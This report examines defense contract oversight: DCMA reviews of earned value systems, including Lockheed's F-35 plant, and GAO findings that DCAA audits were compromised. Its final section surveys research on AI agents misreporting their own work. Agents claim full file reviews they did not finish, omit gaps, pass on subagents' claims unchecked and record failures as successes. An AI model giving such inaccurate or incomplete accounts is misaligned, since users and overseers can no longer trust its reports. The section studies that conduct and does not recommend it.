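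The officer should notify the company within 30 days of receiving the findings. The company has 30 days to reply, and the officer should reach a final decision within another 30. The officer must disapprove the system if a weakness remains in any high-risk guideline, but can choose whether to disapprove it for weaknesses in the other 16. The company then has 45 days to fix the problem or submit a plan with milestones.

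After disapproving a system, the department withholds part of its payments on contracts with the necessary clause. Pratt & Whitney (2013), which makes the F-35's engine, said the maximum was 5 percent of billings after DCMA found its earned value system deficient in four areas. DCMA can reduce the percentage if the company makes significant progress in fixing the deficiencies. The same clause covers five other business systems, including accounting and estimating, and DCAA audits some of them.

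The department releases the money when it approves the system, so the company loses only the use of it until then. If the radar company billed $4 million a month, the department would hold back $2.4 million over a year. At 5 percent interest, the delay would cost the company roughly $60,000. Correcting the system, which may require retraining managers and rebuilding schedules, could easily cost more than that. The threat is stronger for a company that is short of cash, or for one that expects to bid for other contracts, because officials can also recommend against giving it new work.

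### What the data tests can find

One DCMA test looks for changes to the recorded start dates of tasks. According to Steelray, a scheduling software company, the tester takes all the tasks marked as started in last month's schedule and calculates the percentage whose start dates are different in this month's. If the radar company's October schedule had 200 such tasks and its November schedule had new start dates for 14 of them, the result would be 7 percent, and the reviewers could ask the company to explain each change.

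The test catches a false date only if the company later changes it. If the company falsely records in October that a task has begun and never changes the date, the test finds nothing, but if an honest scheduler corrects it in November, the correction counts against the company. A tester can catch some false dates by comparing records, for instance when the schedule shows a task as not started but the earned value report gives credit for it. A company that enters the same false date in every record would pass that check too.

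Reviewers can find retroactive changes with simple addition. The radar company had reported $40 million of actual cost by October. If it reports $5 million for November, the new total should be $45 million. If the total is $43 million, the company has removed $2 million from earlier months. It may have corrected a mistake, which the standard allows, or moved a legitimate cost elsewhere to improve the CPI. The arithmetic only helps reviewers choose which timecards or invoices to check.

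A plausible but wrong estimate of progress is much harder to catch. Suppose a software package has a budget of $5 million, and its manager reports that it is 60 percent complete when it is really 45 percent complete. The company then reports $3 million of earned value instead of $2.25 million. The manager can give a reviewer a checklist that shows 12 of 20 steps as finished. The dates agree, the totals add up, and nothing has changed since last month. The manager ticked three of the steps too early, and a reviewer can find that error only by having someone run the software.

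DCMA runs the tests on the contractor's own data, so a good result, such as a steady CPI, shows only that the records are consistent. The tests are still useful because carelessly kept records often contradict each other, and a contractor hiding an overrun usually has to change something it has already reported.

The integrated baseline review examines the plan for the work rather than the reporting system. The government and the contractor must hold it within 180 days of the contract award and assess whether the baseline covers all the work, puts the tasks in a logical order and provides adequate resources. It happens too early to help verify progress.

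### Lockheed Martin's Fort Worth plant

DCMA reviewed Lockheed Martin's aircraft division in Fort Worth, Texas, in August 2007 to check that the plant's system still met the standard. It had scheduled the visit for August 20 to 31 (DCMA, 2007). The division was developing the F-35, then called the Joint Strike Fighter, and also built the F-22 and F-16.

The reviewers' November 2007 report found that the system failed 19 of the 32 guidelines. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained the report and made it public. Project On Government Oversight's *Pentagon* (2008) recounts that the reviewers wrote that Lockheed did not have the "definition and discipline" to plan and control programs of this size. They also found that Lockheed had used management reserve to alter its own and its subcontractors' performance levels and overruns. Misusing reserve is more serious than missing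 paperwork because it changes the cost figures that the government sees.

The group blamed this misuse for a cut in the F-35's flight testing. GAO had reported that in late 2007 officials approved a "risky and controversial plan" to refill the reserve by building fewer test aircraft and flying fewer tests. In the part of its account that the group quoted, GAO didn't say why the reserve had run low.

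The review also found that Lockheed had overcharged the government by about $267 million over five years for award fees it had wrongly paid to subcontractors. Lockheed then reimbursed the government. An ordinary billing audit might have found the same error, but apparently none had.

DCMA did not withdraw its approval for another three years. John Young, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, threatened to withhold $10 million but found he had no legal authority to do so, according to *EVMS Sword Hangs Over F-35* (2010). The department had withheld $27.9 million from Bell Helicopter over a similar failure, so its authority may have depended on the terms of each contract. At one point the Pentagon told Congress that the Fort Worth plant was non-compliant but, by Lockheed's account to Inside Defense, did not revoke the plant's certification.

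In early October 2010 DCMA withdrew the approval because Lockheed had made too little progress on its plan to correct the problems. Lockheed replied, correctly, that the decision reflected no new findings. It also pointed out that the government was still reviewing the F-35's baseline, which could delay a new audit.

### Buying aircraft without an approved system

The F-35 program office continued to use Lockheed's reports after DCMA withdrew its approval of the company's reporting system. In 2011 the office and Lockheed agreed on a new baseline for the development contract, loaded it into the system and began reporting against it. GAO reported in June 2012 that the office had recorded this as one of its goals met for the year. The office also recorded its cost-control goal for the fourth batch of production aircraft as met, because the projected overrun was smaller than on earlier batches.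 GAO commented that the overrun was still considerable and that the batch was at an early stage.

By January 2012 the first four batches, 63 aircraft in total, were on track for a combined overrun of just over $1 billion, or 11 percent, of which the government's share was about $672 million. The deliveries were easier to interpret, because the buyer can count aircraft without relying on the contractor's accounting. Lockheed had expected to deliver 31 production aircraft by the end of 2011 and had delivered 9.

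In December 2011, 14 months after DCMA withdrew its approval, Lockheed won a $4 billion contract for 30 more F-35s. DCMA now had the legal power to withhold payments and was holding back 2 percent. It raised the rate to 5 percent in June 2012 because Lockheed had not made satisfactory progress, according to *Government Withholding Payments for Inadequate Business System* (2012), a blog post that relays a report in Aviation Week. But according to GAO's report from the same month, officials from DCMA and the program office thought Lockheed was on track for approval that year.

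Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing Bloomberg, reported that the amount withheld had reached $46.5 million by late October 2012. Lockheed's president, Chris Kubasik, had just told reporters that DCMA had approved the company's correction plan and that "everybody is satisfied with the progress that we are making". In November DCMA rejected the plan for lack of progress. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* of March 2013, DCMA had found in 2012 that the system still failed 13 guidelines. The program office's list of goals for 2012 shows the failed audit next to a goal of improving production cost performance, which the office considered met because "cost indices improved". Those indices presumably came from the system that had failed the audit. Falling labor hours also suggested improvement, but Lockheed recorded those as well.

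DCMA approved the system again in late 2013, six years after the report that found 19 failures. Lockheed Martin's *Earned Value Management System Is Recertified* (2013) quotes a DCMA official who called compliance "a condition for doing business with the Department of Defense", although Lockheed had done billions of dollars of business with the department without it. At 5 percent interest, losing the use of $46.5 million for the 13 months before approval would have cost about $2.5 million, or only 0.06 percent of a $4 billion contract. The department needed the aircraft and nobody else could build them, so it could not credibly threaten to stop buying.

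Besides using Lockheed's reports, the department had three independent teams examine the program's costs, manufacturing and engine in 2009 and 2010. Its estimate of the total cost rose from $278.5 billion in the 2007 baseline to $382.5 billion in June 2010, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011). The estimate covers decades of future purchases, so the increase doesn't measure how wrong Lockheed's monthly reports were. But the department learned the scale of the problem by sending in its own experts instead of waiting for Lockheed's reporting system to pass review.

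### Whether approval leads to better forecasts

Careful records of costs and progress give a company better information to forecast from, but the two best-known cases don't settle whether approval of its reporting system improves its forecasts. The A-12's forecasts failed although its contractors had sound systems. Fort Worth had a poor system and large overruns, but GAO attributed the F-35's troubles largely to developing, testing and producing the aircraft at the same time, and to managers who were slow to acknowledge problems. The projected overruns on the second, third and fourth batches were 14, 13 and 7 percent, so cost performance seemed to improve well before DCMA approved the system.

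A better test would compare forecast errors on contracts just above and just below $100 million. Since 2015 the department has required a formal compliance finding only above that amount, so if approval matters, forecasts should be more accurate above it. Nathan used a similar method for certified cost data. A company with an approved system can also use it on smaller contracts, which would make any difference harder to detect. Researchers could limit the group below the threshold to companies with no contract above it, although those companies probably differ from large ones in other ways.

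Until someone does this, the strongest evidence for reviews is what they found, such as the misused reserve and the $267 million in Fort Worth. These findings suggest that a review can find serious errors, but they don't show how much more accurate Lockheed's forecasts became after it fixed its system.

### Fewer contracts, lighter reviews

The rules that took effect in February 2026 set the following requirements for defense contracts.

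| Contract | Earned value requirement |
|---|---|
| Cost or incentive, $100 million or more | A system that the government has formally found compliant |
| Cost or incentive, $50 million to $100 million | A system that follows the standard, with no formal finding |
| Cost or incentive, below $50 million | Optional, depending on risk |
| Firm-fixed-price, any size | Discouraged, and officials need a waiver to require it |
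| Primarily for software, any size | Exempt |

The requirement previously began at $20 million. NASA aligned its thresholds with the Defense Department's in June 2025. Raising the threshold to $50 million will also make it harder to study how useful earned value management is, because many contracts below that amount will no longer produce the reports researchers need.

The software exemption makes sense for programs that release working versions every few months, because the buyer can try the product instead of reading about its progress. But it applies to every contract that is mainly for software, including any that deliver everything at the end. Estimates of progress are also most often a matter of opinion in software. Lockheed released the first training version of the F-35's software to flight testing three years later than the 2006 plan called for. The F-35 contracts are mainly for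 aircraft, so they would still need earned value reports today.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, has gone further by having contractors assess their own systems. Since September 2025 it has been responsible for judging the systems used on its own projects, and it has simplified the process so that it can respond quickly to threats. NNSA staff still go through a checklist of the guidelines, examine samples of data and conduct interviews, and the agency requires a certification review for projects that cost more than $300 million. If staff do these checks thoroughly, the self-assessment just saves them preparation, but if they are short of time, they may end up relying on the contractor's description of its own system as well as on the reports the system produces.

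In August 2026, the Pentagon's heads of acquisition and finance issued an open letter on streamlining the requirements for business systems. *War Department Releases Open Letter to Defense Industry Stakeholders* (Vergun, 2026) reports that they addressed it to the defense industry and the department's own buying staff, and set an August 31 deadline for responses. The letter doesn't commit the department to any particular cut. The responses will probably lean toward fewer requirements, because the companies that pay for compliance have more reason to reply than a program manager who might one day miss the data.

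Critics say the reviews have turned earned value into a box-checking exercise. Humphreys & Associates describes companies that break their data into excessive detail and follow restrictive rules until the system is "cumbersome and painful to use". It says customers then see earned value as a cost with no benefit. The firm has an interest in the complaint because it sells advice on trimming these systems, but it also earns money from compliance and defends earned value itself. The number of tests supports its point. DCMA still has 142, the same as in 2022, though it now sorts them into 60 standard, 10 conditional and 72 low-priority tests. A company that expects all 142 has a reason to work on passing them instead of checking whether its forecast is right.

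One argument for compliance reviews is that contractors' systems deteriorate without them. James Finley, a senior Pentagon acquisition official, told the Project On Government Oversight in 2008 that the loss of emphasis on earned value was "an unintended consequence of 1990s acquisition reform". When DCMA began reviewing systems closely again, it found serious failures at Lockheed in Fort Worth, at Bell Helicopter and in General Dynamics' work on an amphibious vehicle for the Marines. These reviews measured compliance with the guidelines, so they can't prove that forecasts had become worse. DCMA may also have started with the companies that worried it most. But Fort Worth's reserve and billing problems had real consequences, and Lockheed had not corrected them before the review.

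DCMA also has the cheaper option of reassessing an approved system when somebody reports a problem with it. Humphreys & Associates' *EVMS Center Business Practice 5* summarizes the agency's 2023 procedure, in which a program manager, an earned value specialist or another interested office can identify the problem. The assessment concentrates on the affected part of the system, and one of its main aims is to ensure accurate performance data. This spares companies with no known problems from reassessment, but it works only if somebody notices a problem and is willing to report it. Captain Elberfeld's handling of the A-12 suggests that a program manager can't always be relied on to ask for a review.

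## When the auditors were not independent: the Defense Contract Audit Agency

The government relies on DCAA to assess contractors' figures independently of both the contractors and the officials who want contracts signed. In reports published in July 2008 and September 2009, GAO found that both groups had influenced audits and that DCAA managers had overruled their auditors without evidence.

Most of the audits GAO examined covered a contractor's systems rather than a particular price. DCAA's auditors tested how a company estimated its costs, kept its accounts or prepared its invoices, and rated the system "adequate", "inadequate in part" or "inadequate". A company needed an adequate accounting system to win a cost-reimbursement contract. If its billing system was adequate, DCAA could let it send invoices straight to the payment office without government review.

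### Complaints from three California offices

The 2008 investigation began after DCAA auditors in California complained to GAO's fraud hotline. Over two years, GAO interviewed more than 50 people, examined 14 audits at two offices, and reviewed how a third office handled price proposals. It found that the auditors' working papers did not support the published opinion in any of the 14 audits. In 10 of them, managers moved the original auditor or supervisor to other work, and the replacement then dropped findings.

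One audit examined the system that one of the five largest defense contractors used to estimate labor hours. DCAA had found the system inadequate in 2000 and 2001. When the follow-up audit began in March 2002, the head of DCAA's office at the company agreed to the audit's terms in a "letter of understanding". The auditors would examine proposals from a known four-month period, review each one at three stages, tell the company what to correct, and judge only the corrected version. Normally they would have let the company finish its proposals and then picked some at random.

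Even with this help, the company could not produce acceptable estimates. The auditors found a risk of $11 million in unsupported labor charges and drafted an opinion of "inadequate in part". The company objected, and the head of the office threatened the senior auditor with personnel action unless he changed the opinion. An Air Force official who knew about the threat advised him to give in and keep his job. He made the changes, and in February 2003 DCAA rated the system adequate. The head of the office was later transferred to manage the second office, where she oversaw the audits in 10 of GAO's other cases.

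DCAA denied any advance agreement and said the evidence did not support the harsher opinion. However, the Defense Department's Inspector General had already reviewed the same working papers and agreed with the original auditors.

### An audit that stood in the way of a contract

The same company had developed rockets assuming that about three quarters of its launches would be for private customers. Most of that business disappeared when phone companies chose towers over satellites, which left the company with idle equipment and production capacity. Its proposals to the Air Force included some of the resulting costs, which it described as "unabsorbed". In July 2005, DCAA gave one proposal an adverse opinion, its worst rating. The Air Force's lawyers advised that the Air Force could not negotiate the contract if the revised proposal also received an adverse opinion.

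That December, officials from the Air Force, the company, DCMA and DCAA met to discuss how to remove the obstacle. After watching the company demonstrate its accounting, DCAA's regional audit manager decided that it had not broken the accounting standards. Her auditors told GAO that she instructed them to leave compliance problems out of their working papers. In April 2006 they submitted a draft with another adverse opinion, partly because the company had not supplied the data they needed to identify its commercial losses. By their account, she told them to change the opinion to "inadequate in part". The Air Force signed a contract worth $968 million on June 1.

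DCAA denied that outside pressure had affected the opinion and said the working papers contained no evidence that the manager had ordered the change. But if she did tell the auditors what to leave out, the working papers would be unlikely to show it.

The Inspector General's staff then conducted their own audit. Kutz (2009), GAO's head of forensic audits, told a House panel in *Defense Management* that it had confirmed GAO's findings. The staff concluded that the manager had not exercised impartial judgement and that the disputed costs included losses from the company's commercial business. The disputed costs came to $271 million, and the Air Force had already paid $101 million of that. The Inspector General recommended withholding the rest and stopping negotiations over another $114 million. When Kutz testified, DCAA's audit of the costs and a criminal investigation were still under way,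 so the final loss was unknown.

The rule against negotiating after an adverse opinion gave the auditors power over the contract, but it also gave the buyer as strong a reason as the seller to want a better opinion. The auditors' only protection from pressure was a manager who had attended the meetings with both the buyer and the seller.

### Findings that disappeared

Supervisors at the second office often dropped findings without checking whether they were right. In 2005 an auditor tested $203,263 of the roughly $11 million in corporate costs that an engineering company had charged directly to its business units. She found that the company had charged $47,955 of the sample, or 24 percent, to the wrong place, and asked to test more. Her supervisor refused, judging the errors too small to matter compared with the company's $1.05 billion of general overhead.

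That comparison is misleading because nobody had tested the $1.05 billion. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole $11 million, the errors would come to about $2.6 million. The true figure could have been much lower or higher, because the auditor had not chosen the sample to be representative and it was small. In one group of costs worth $2.8 million, she had tested only $81.

The auditors could also be wrong. An auditor examining another contractor's billing system found $246,000 of overbilling, which the company had refunded, and possibly $3.5 million more. DCAA replaced the auditor and the supervisor, and their successors changed the opinion from "inadequate" to "adequate". In 2008 a DCAA review concluded that the $3.5 million finding had come from a flawed procedure. GAO objected that the new supervisor had deleted the finding without having anyone repeat the test properly.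 DCAA withdrew the report but let the company continue billing without prior review, because other audits had found no billing problems.

By July 2008, DCAA had repeated four of the audits with new staff. Three found significant deficiencies where the old audits had found none, and the fourth confirmed the original opinion. GAO did not check the new audits, and at least one found a different problem from those the supervisor had dropped. The results still suggest that some of the favorable opinions were wrong as well as poorly documented.

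### Pressure on staff who talked

GAO described a "generally abusive" environment at two of the offices. Auditors who questioned instructions to drop findings, or who spoke to investigators, faced reprimands, reassignment and threats of discipline. Managers at one office told staff in meetings that they could be suspended or dismissed for speaking ill of the agency or a colleague. The managers also asked probationary trainees what they had told GAO. Some auditors had to write memos of up to 30 pages about their conversations with investigators, which took time from audits with fixed deadlines.

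DCAA replied that GAO had given it no facts to support this conclusion. GAO had withheld names and incidents because the auditors feared retaliation, which made the accusations hard for DCAA to investigate or rebut. GAO later found that a senior auditor who testified to the Senate in September 2008 had been rated two levels lower after she complained to the hotline. Supervisors responsible for deficient audits at her office had received high ratings and cash awards, and one had been promoted.

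DCAA said it disagreed with the "totality" of GAO's conclusions, though it accepted that some audits had needed more work and that supervisors had not properly documented why they dropped many findings. It said it had no evidence that anyone had removed findings "willfully". It also noted that the three offices had completed over 2,800 assignments in fiscal years 2005 to 2007. This is a fair objection to generalizing from the 2008 report, because GAO looked at audits that had already drawn complaints.

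### Sixty-nine assignments at seven offices

The 2009 report addressed part of that objection by covering all five of DCAA's regions. GAO chose seven offices and examined 37 audits of contractors' systems and 32 assignments on invoices, overpayments and claimed costs. It found serious deficiencies in 65 of the 69 and lesser ones in the other four.

One DCAA team spent 530 hours auditing the billing system of a research center that received $1.5 billion a year in federal funds. The center had no billing system because it drew its money from a line of credit. Other auditors had already examined how it managed its cash, so the DCAA team rewrote their documents to fit the steps in DCAA's standard billing audit and reported that the controls were adequate. DCAA later agreed that it could have used the existing audit.

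The most serious case involved one of the largest contractors in Iraq. After nearly two years of work, the auditors listed eight significant deficiencies in the company's accounting system. The company replied that the auditors had misunderstood procedures it was still developing. Supervisors then told staff to delete some working papers and create others, and in one case to copy a former supervisor's signature onto a new document to make it look as if he had approved it. In August 2006, DCAA rated the system adequate, dropping five of the deficiencies and turning the other three into suggestions. The supervisor who had ordered the copied signature became the quality assurance manager for the western region, responsible for checking thousands of audits.

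At another large contractor, auditors found the billing system partly inadequate, helped the company write new procedures, and then audited and approved those procedures. The company's controls may have improved, but the auditors were judging their own work.

GAO deliberately picked offices that reported mostly favorable opinions, where lax auditing was more likely, rather than drawing a statistical sample, so its 94 percent failure rate doesn't apply to DCAA as a whole. In DCAA's broader internal quality reviews, 19 of 40 offices reviewed in fiscal years 2007 and 2008 had at least two audits with two or more significant breaches of auditing standards or agency policy. That is nearly half of the offices, though still a much better result than GAO's.

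GAO also didn't redo the audits, so it could not say how many of the opinions were wrong or how much money the government had lost. A contractor's system may have been good even if the auditor barely tested it.

### What a sample of three can show

The most common problem was too little testing. In 33 of the 37 system audits, the auditors did not test enough to support their opinions and often checked only two, three or five transactions. GAO compared this with federal guidance for financial audits, which sets a minimum sample of 45 when testing a control.

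Suppose a contractor makes errors in one invoice out of every ten, and an auditor picks three at random. The chance that all three are correct is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The auditor would therefore miss the problem about three times in four. The table shows the chance of finding no errors in samples of different sizes.

| Invoices tested | If 1 in 20 is wrong | If 1 in 10 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
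| 3 | 86% | 73% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% |
| 45 | 10% | 1% |

The auditors' real chances of finding errors were probably worse than this. They rarely chose invoices at random, and many auditors only checked that the totals added up, without looking at evidence that the government had received what it was paying for. At one company that billed the government over $1 billion a year, the auditor tested fewer than 20 of 5,530 invoices and reported that the government could keep relying on the company's procedures. A year later, GAO found that the company had overcharged the FBI by more than $400,000 for labor and first-class travel during the same period.

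### Why auditors tested so little

In fiscal year 2008, DCAA had about 3,600 auditors and aimed to complete over 30,000 assignments. GAO put the average at about 10 reports a year per auditor, or roughly one every five weeks. Managers set a budget of hours for each audit, and some auditors worked unpaid to stay within it. The 530 hours on the nonexistent billing system equal about 13 weeks of one person's full-time work.

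DCAA measured productivity by dividing the contract dollars an auditor examined by the hours spent. An auditor who reviewed a $200 million proposal in 100 hours scored $2 million an hour. If the auditor took 400 hours and found an overcharge, the score fell to $500,000 an hour. The measure therefore penalized extra testing even when it found an overcharge. One auditor asked for more hours because Army investigators suspected the contractor of fraud. DCAA lowered the auditor's performance rating for doing too much testing and exceeding the budget.

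Several managers told GAO that DCAA emphasized output and low cost because it feared the government would hire private firms to do its work. To keep costs down, DCAA capped the pay grade of experienced auditors and often gave audits to new recruits. At the third California office, two supervisors signed 62 reports on proposals connected with $6.4 billion of contract negotiations. They generally didn't review the final working papers until after issuing the reports. Contracting officers wanted these reports in 20 to 30 days and sometimes asked the auditors not to mention that information was missing.

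Those requests had priority, so offices put off audits of contractors' systems until late in the year. The second California office issued 92 percent of its fiscal year 2005 reports on these audits in the last two weeks of the year, when managers needed them to meet their targets.

DCAA's mission statement supported this way of working. It told the agency to perform audits and give financial advice to the officials who award and manage contracts, and didn't mention taxpayers or the public. By that standard, a quick favorable report served those officials well, while an adverse one delayed a contract they wanted. An auditor at another office told GAO that he had skipped tests because "the contractor would not appreciate it".

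A favorable opinion also saved the auditors work. DCAA had to review a contractor's invoices before payment unless the contractor had permission to bill directly. DCAA also decided whether to grant that permission, so it could avoid these reviews by rating the contractor's billing system adequate. It had let 14 of the 16 contractors whose billing audits GAO examined bill directly.

### How one opinion affected hundreds of audits

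DCAA's auditors decided how much to test partly based on their colleagues' earlier opinions. If those colleagues had judged a contractor's systems adequate, the auditors rated the risk as low and tested less. This is a sensible way to use limited staff if the earlier audits were thorough.

Suppose DCAA rates the radar company's accounting system adequate after checking three transactions. The next year, an auditor who reviews the company's claim for its annual costs sees the rating and checks fewer invoices than usual. Another auditor also relies on the rating and checks less of the company's proposal for a follow-on contract. Neither finds a problem, and their reports seem to confirm that the system is sound. When the system is due for another audit two to four years later, the auditor sees a contractor with a clean record and rates the risk low again.

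Each of the later auditors has followed the rules, but nobody has tested the system properly. The officials who paid the invoices relied on DCAA's reviews and didn't repeat them.

By September 2009, DCAA had withdrawn 80 reports because their evidence was outdated, insufficient or inconsistent with their conclusions. Of these, 24 were opinions on contractors' systems that auditors had used to plan later work. GAO concluded that the withdrawn reports had made hundreds of other audits less reliable, along with decisions covering billions of dollars. GAO didn't show that those later audits had reached the wrong answers. Few of them could have corrected the original mistake, because auditors looked less closely when the risk rating was low.

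### The checks on the auditors

DCAA's own reviewers re-examined a selection of finished audits and often found the same faults as GAO, but their managers passed the offices anyway. DCAA failed only one of the 40 offices in the 2007 and 2008 reviews. It counted an audit as acceptable if the auditor had "demonstrated professional judgment", which let it overlook specific failures.

At the third California office, DCAA's regional reviewers found 28 systemic deficiencies across 9 of 11 audits. The agency described the result as 93 percent compliance because it counted the yes and no answers to over 1,000 questions. An audit can pass most items on a long checklist even if nobody reviewed the work before publication.

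The Inspector General's office then checked DCAA's quality control. Its 2007 review listed many serious problems but concluded that the system was adequate. GAO asked the office to reconsider that conclusion and decide whether to withdraw the report. The office agreed only to reconsider. So the supervisors, DCAA's quality reviewers and the Inspector General had each seen evidence of poor audits and still given a favorable overall opinion, much as the auditors had done with contractors.

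### What changed after the reports

DCAA dropped 18 performance measures in September 2008, including the productivity targets, and put more emphasis on audit quality. It told managers that the hours budgeted for an audit were for planning and should not affect anyone's rating. GAO telephoned 17 auditors at 15 offices to check. At 13 of the offices, auditors said managers had relaxed the limits on hours, though one auditor in the western region still felt a lot of pressure to meet them.

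One of the new targets was for 45 percent of reports to contain findings, compared with 41 percent in 2008. GAO thought the target might improve accountability but said that findings should depend on the evidence. Such a target could push an office with honest contractors to report trivial faults, just as the old targets had pushed auditors to report none.

Office managers now had to sign every report, which stopped supervisors from issuing favorable opinions on their own. This rule would not have helped in the estimating-system case, where the head of the office had demanded the change herself. A more useful reform let auditors take a disagreement over an opinion as high as DCAA's director. The agency also withdrew its auditors from teams that helped choose contractors and moved quality reviews to headquarters.

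In December 2008, DCAA abolished the rating "inadequate in part", so a contractor with one significant deficiency would get the same rating as a contractor with many. GAO thought this could be unfair to companies with less severe problems. The change removed a convenient compromise, which the regional manager had used in the launch case. But it also made reporting a single deficiency more consequential, which may have increased the pressure to report none.

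DCAA set up an anonymous website for complaints about the new measures, and it had received about 150 by the end of May 2009. More than 40 percent concerned the western region. Headquarters staff told GAO that the region's managers had refused in several cases to take disciplinary action, and that the staff who handled complaints could do nothing about it.

The agency also expected to add 700 staff by 2011. It had shrunk from almost 6,000 auditors in 1989 to about 3,500 in 2007. From fiscal year 2002 to 2008, the value of new defense contracts rose from $171 billion to $383 billion a year, or from about $49 million to $106 million per DCAA employee, without adjusting for inflation. GAO wanted DCAA to decide first which audits carried the most risk, since some audits were unnecessary. DCAA's director replied that laws, regulations and DCMA's requests largely determined what it audited.

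### Proposals for greater independence

GAO suggested that Congress give DCAA some of the protections that inspectors general have. The Senate would confirm the director, who would serve a fixed term of five to seven years. The agency would have its own lawyers and budget, the power to question contractors' employees, and a duty to report its results publicly. Congress could later make DCAA report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense instead of the Comptroller, or replace it with a separate agency that audits contracts for the whole government.

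The Defense Department accepted nearly all of GAO's recommendations on how DCAA should do its work, but it opposed most of these changes. It argued that Senate confirmation would bring politics into the job and could leave it vacant for long periods. It also said a separate budget would make it harder to move money into DCAA, as the department was then doing, and that the Deputy Secretary had no time to supervise an audit agency. Instead, it planned an appeals process for cases where DCAA disagreed with how officials had settled its findings.

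Some of these objections have merit, and GAO thought it would be unwise to move DCAA before fixing its management. A director with a fixed term might have resisted the Air Force, but the regional manager in the launch case would still have decided what her auditors could write. Protecting the director helps only if auditors lower down can rely on that protection. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2012, Congress adopted one of the milder ideas by requiring DCAA to report to it every year. It has not created a separate agency, so DCAA remains part of the department whose contracts it audits.

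### From 300 offices to 23 hubs

In 2008, DCAA managed more than 300 offices and smaller outposts through five regions that had considerable autonomy. GAO thought this had weakened headquarters' control, since regions could decide for themselves whether to withdraw a bad report or discipline a manager. The consolidation into 23 hubs that Federal News Network described in 2026 could make supervision easier. Auditors based farther from a company may also find it easier to disagree with its managers.

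Locating auditors away from a plant also has drawbacks, because an auditor who has to travel is likely to visit less often and know less about the plant. Auditors sometimes use visits to compare employees with their time cards. In one of GAO's 2008 cases, such a check found errors in 3 of 18 cards, and a repeat of the audit in 2008 found eight significant deficiencies in the company's labor accounting.

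The consolidation may do little to make auditors more independent at the largest companies, because DCAA plans to keep staff at key contractor sites. All three of the 2008 cases in which GAO found that outsiders had influenced the auditors came from DCAA offices at the sites of two of the five largest contractors.

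## How accurate AI agents' reports of their own work are

DCAA's auditors could compare a contractor's figures with its invoices and timecards. AI agents leave similar evidence, because the software that runs them logs every file they open and every command they run. Researchers have begun to compare these logs with agents' reports. They have studied four kinds of report: the summary an agent writes after a task, its estimate of how likely it is to succeed, the reasoning it writes as it works, and its answer when asked whether it broke the rules.

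An agent's report can be wrong because of error, deception or overconfidence. Suppose an agent has to review 40 files, reads 30 and reports a complete review. It may have lost track of which files it had opened, which is an error. Or it may have noted in its reasoning that it had skipped ten files and left this out of the report so that the user would accept the work, which is deception. An agent is overconfident if, for instance, it puts its chance of success at 90 percent on tasks where it succeeds half the time. The log shows that a report is false but not why. Researchers need many predictions and outcomes to establish overconfidence, and to establish deception they need evidence that the agent had the correct information when it wrote something else.

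### Summaries of finished work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI models five review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. Each model did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. Every model could hold all the files for a job in memory at once, so none had to skip files because of length. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the log. Another AI model then compared each agent's report with the list of files it hadn't read.

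The table shows the results for four of the models and for all 12 together, as percentages of runs.

| Model | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All 12 models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

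When agents skipped files, they failed to disclose it 80 percent of the time. Grok 4.6 claimed a complete review it hadn't done in 8 percent of runs and left the gap out of its report in another 54 percent. It seems the most honest of the four if only false statements count, but TINA would treat the omissions as defects too, because certified data must be complete as well as accurate. By that standard, Grok misled its reader in 62 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 36 percent.

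The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, while agents that had read from every file missed 32 percent. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their readers knew that the rest still needed checking.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The researchers designed the jobs to make thorough review difficult, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse.

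In a second experiment with six of the models, the researchers required agents to delegate part of the review to other agents. The agents then covered more files, but when a review was still incomplete, the report did not disclose this in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Prime contractors had a similar problem with subcontractors' data. Anthropic acknowledges that its Claude model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", as Smyth and colleagues note.

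The figure from ordinary work is lower but still substantial. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled real conversations between programmers and coding agents and checked one report from each against the agent's earlier records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. Many of these claims may have been untested, and a report with one bad claim may contain many good ones.

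The most common problem in the cases studied was overstated success. In one case, a programmer reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when needed. The programmer restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction it was meant to run, because each one began with a comment. The agent had done real work but was wrong about the result, and its false report can be explained without deception.

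Other researchers have checked agents' claims of success against the state of the system the agent was supposed to change. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used tasks in simulated personal apps, where a program can check whether the agent made the requested change. Among agents that signal when they have finished, 76 percent of failures came with a claim of success. If such an agent failed 30 percent of its tasks, about 23 percent of all its tasks would end in a false claim. *From Language to Action* (2026) reports that, in tests with simulated robots, every model that failed a task sometimes recorded the failure as a success, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so every time it failed.

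Users' complaints confirm that AI agents misreport their work outside laboratories too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported, and in 679 of them, or 10.3 percent, agents had misstated their own actions. These complaints can't show how often agents do this, because people rarely post about accurate reports and can't complain about false ones they haven't noticed.

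The people and AI models that check agents' reports can also be wrong. Advani found that AI models acting as judges often took an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it had finished the task. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which covers papers written by AI research agents, points out that most evidence of unreliable reports comes from expert reviewers or a single AI judge. Errors in checking are less of a problem for the file-review experiment, because the researchers took the list of unread files directly from the logs and used the judge only to interpret the agent's wording.

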